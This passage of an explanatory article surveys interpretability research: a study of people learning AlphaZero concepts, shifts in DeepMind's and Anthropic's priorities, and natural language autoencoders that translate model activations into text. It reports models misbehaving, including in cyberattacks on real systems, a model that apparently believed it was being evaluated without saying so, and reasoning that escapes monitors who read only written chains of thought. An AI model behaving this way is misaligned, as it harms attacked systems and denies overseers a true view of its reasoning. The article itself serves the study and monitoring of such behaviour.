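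The study suggests that people can learn new concepts from a network, although it included only four players and practice may explain part of their improvement. A network may therefore be understandable in human terms even if its concepts are unfamiliar. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero people could learn this way, because the researchers had discarded the concepts that were hard to teach.

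### Interpretability without a complete explanation

Some of the main research teams no longer prioritize explaining networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

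Lindsey's reasons are that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and that the practical need has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning could miss more. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems.

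One approach the team considers promising is to translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model appeared to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods.

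Researchers don't have to guess in advance what shape a concept will have, which avoids some of the bias in searches for rings. But the training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activation, and a description could do that without accurately describing what the first model is computing. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
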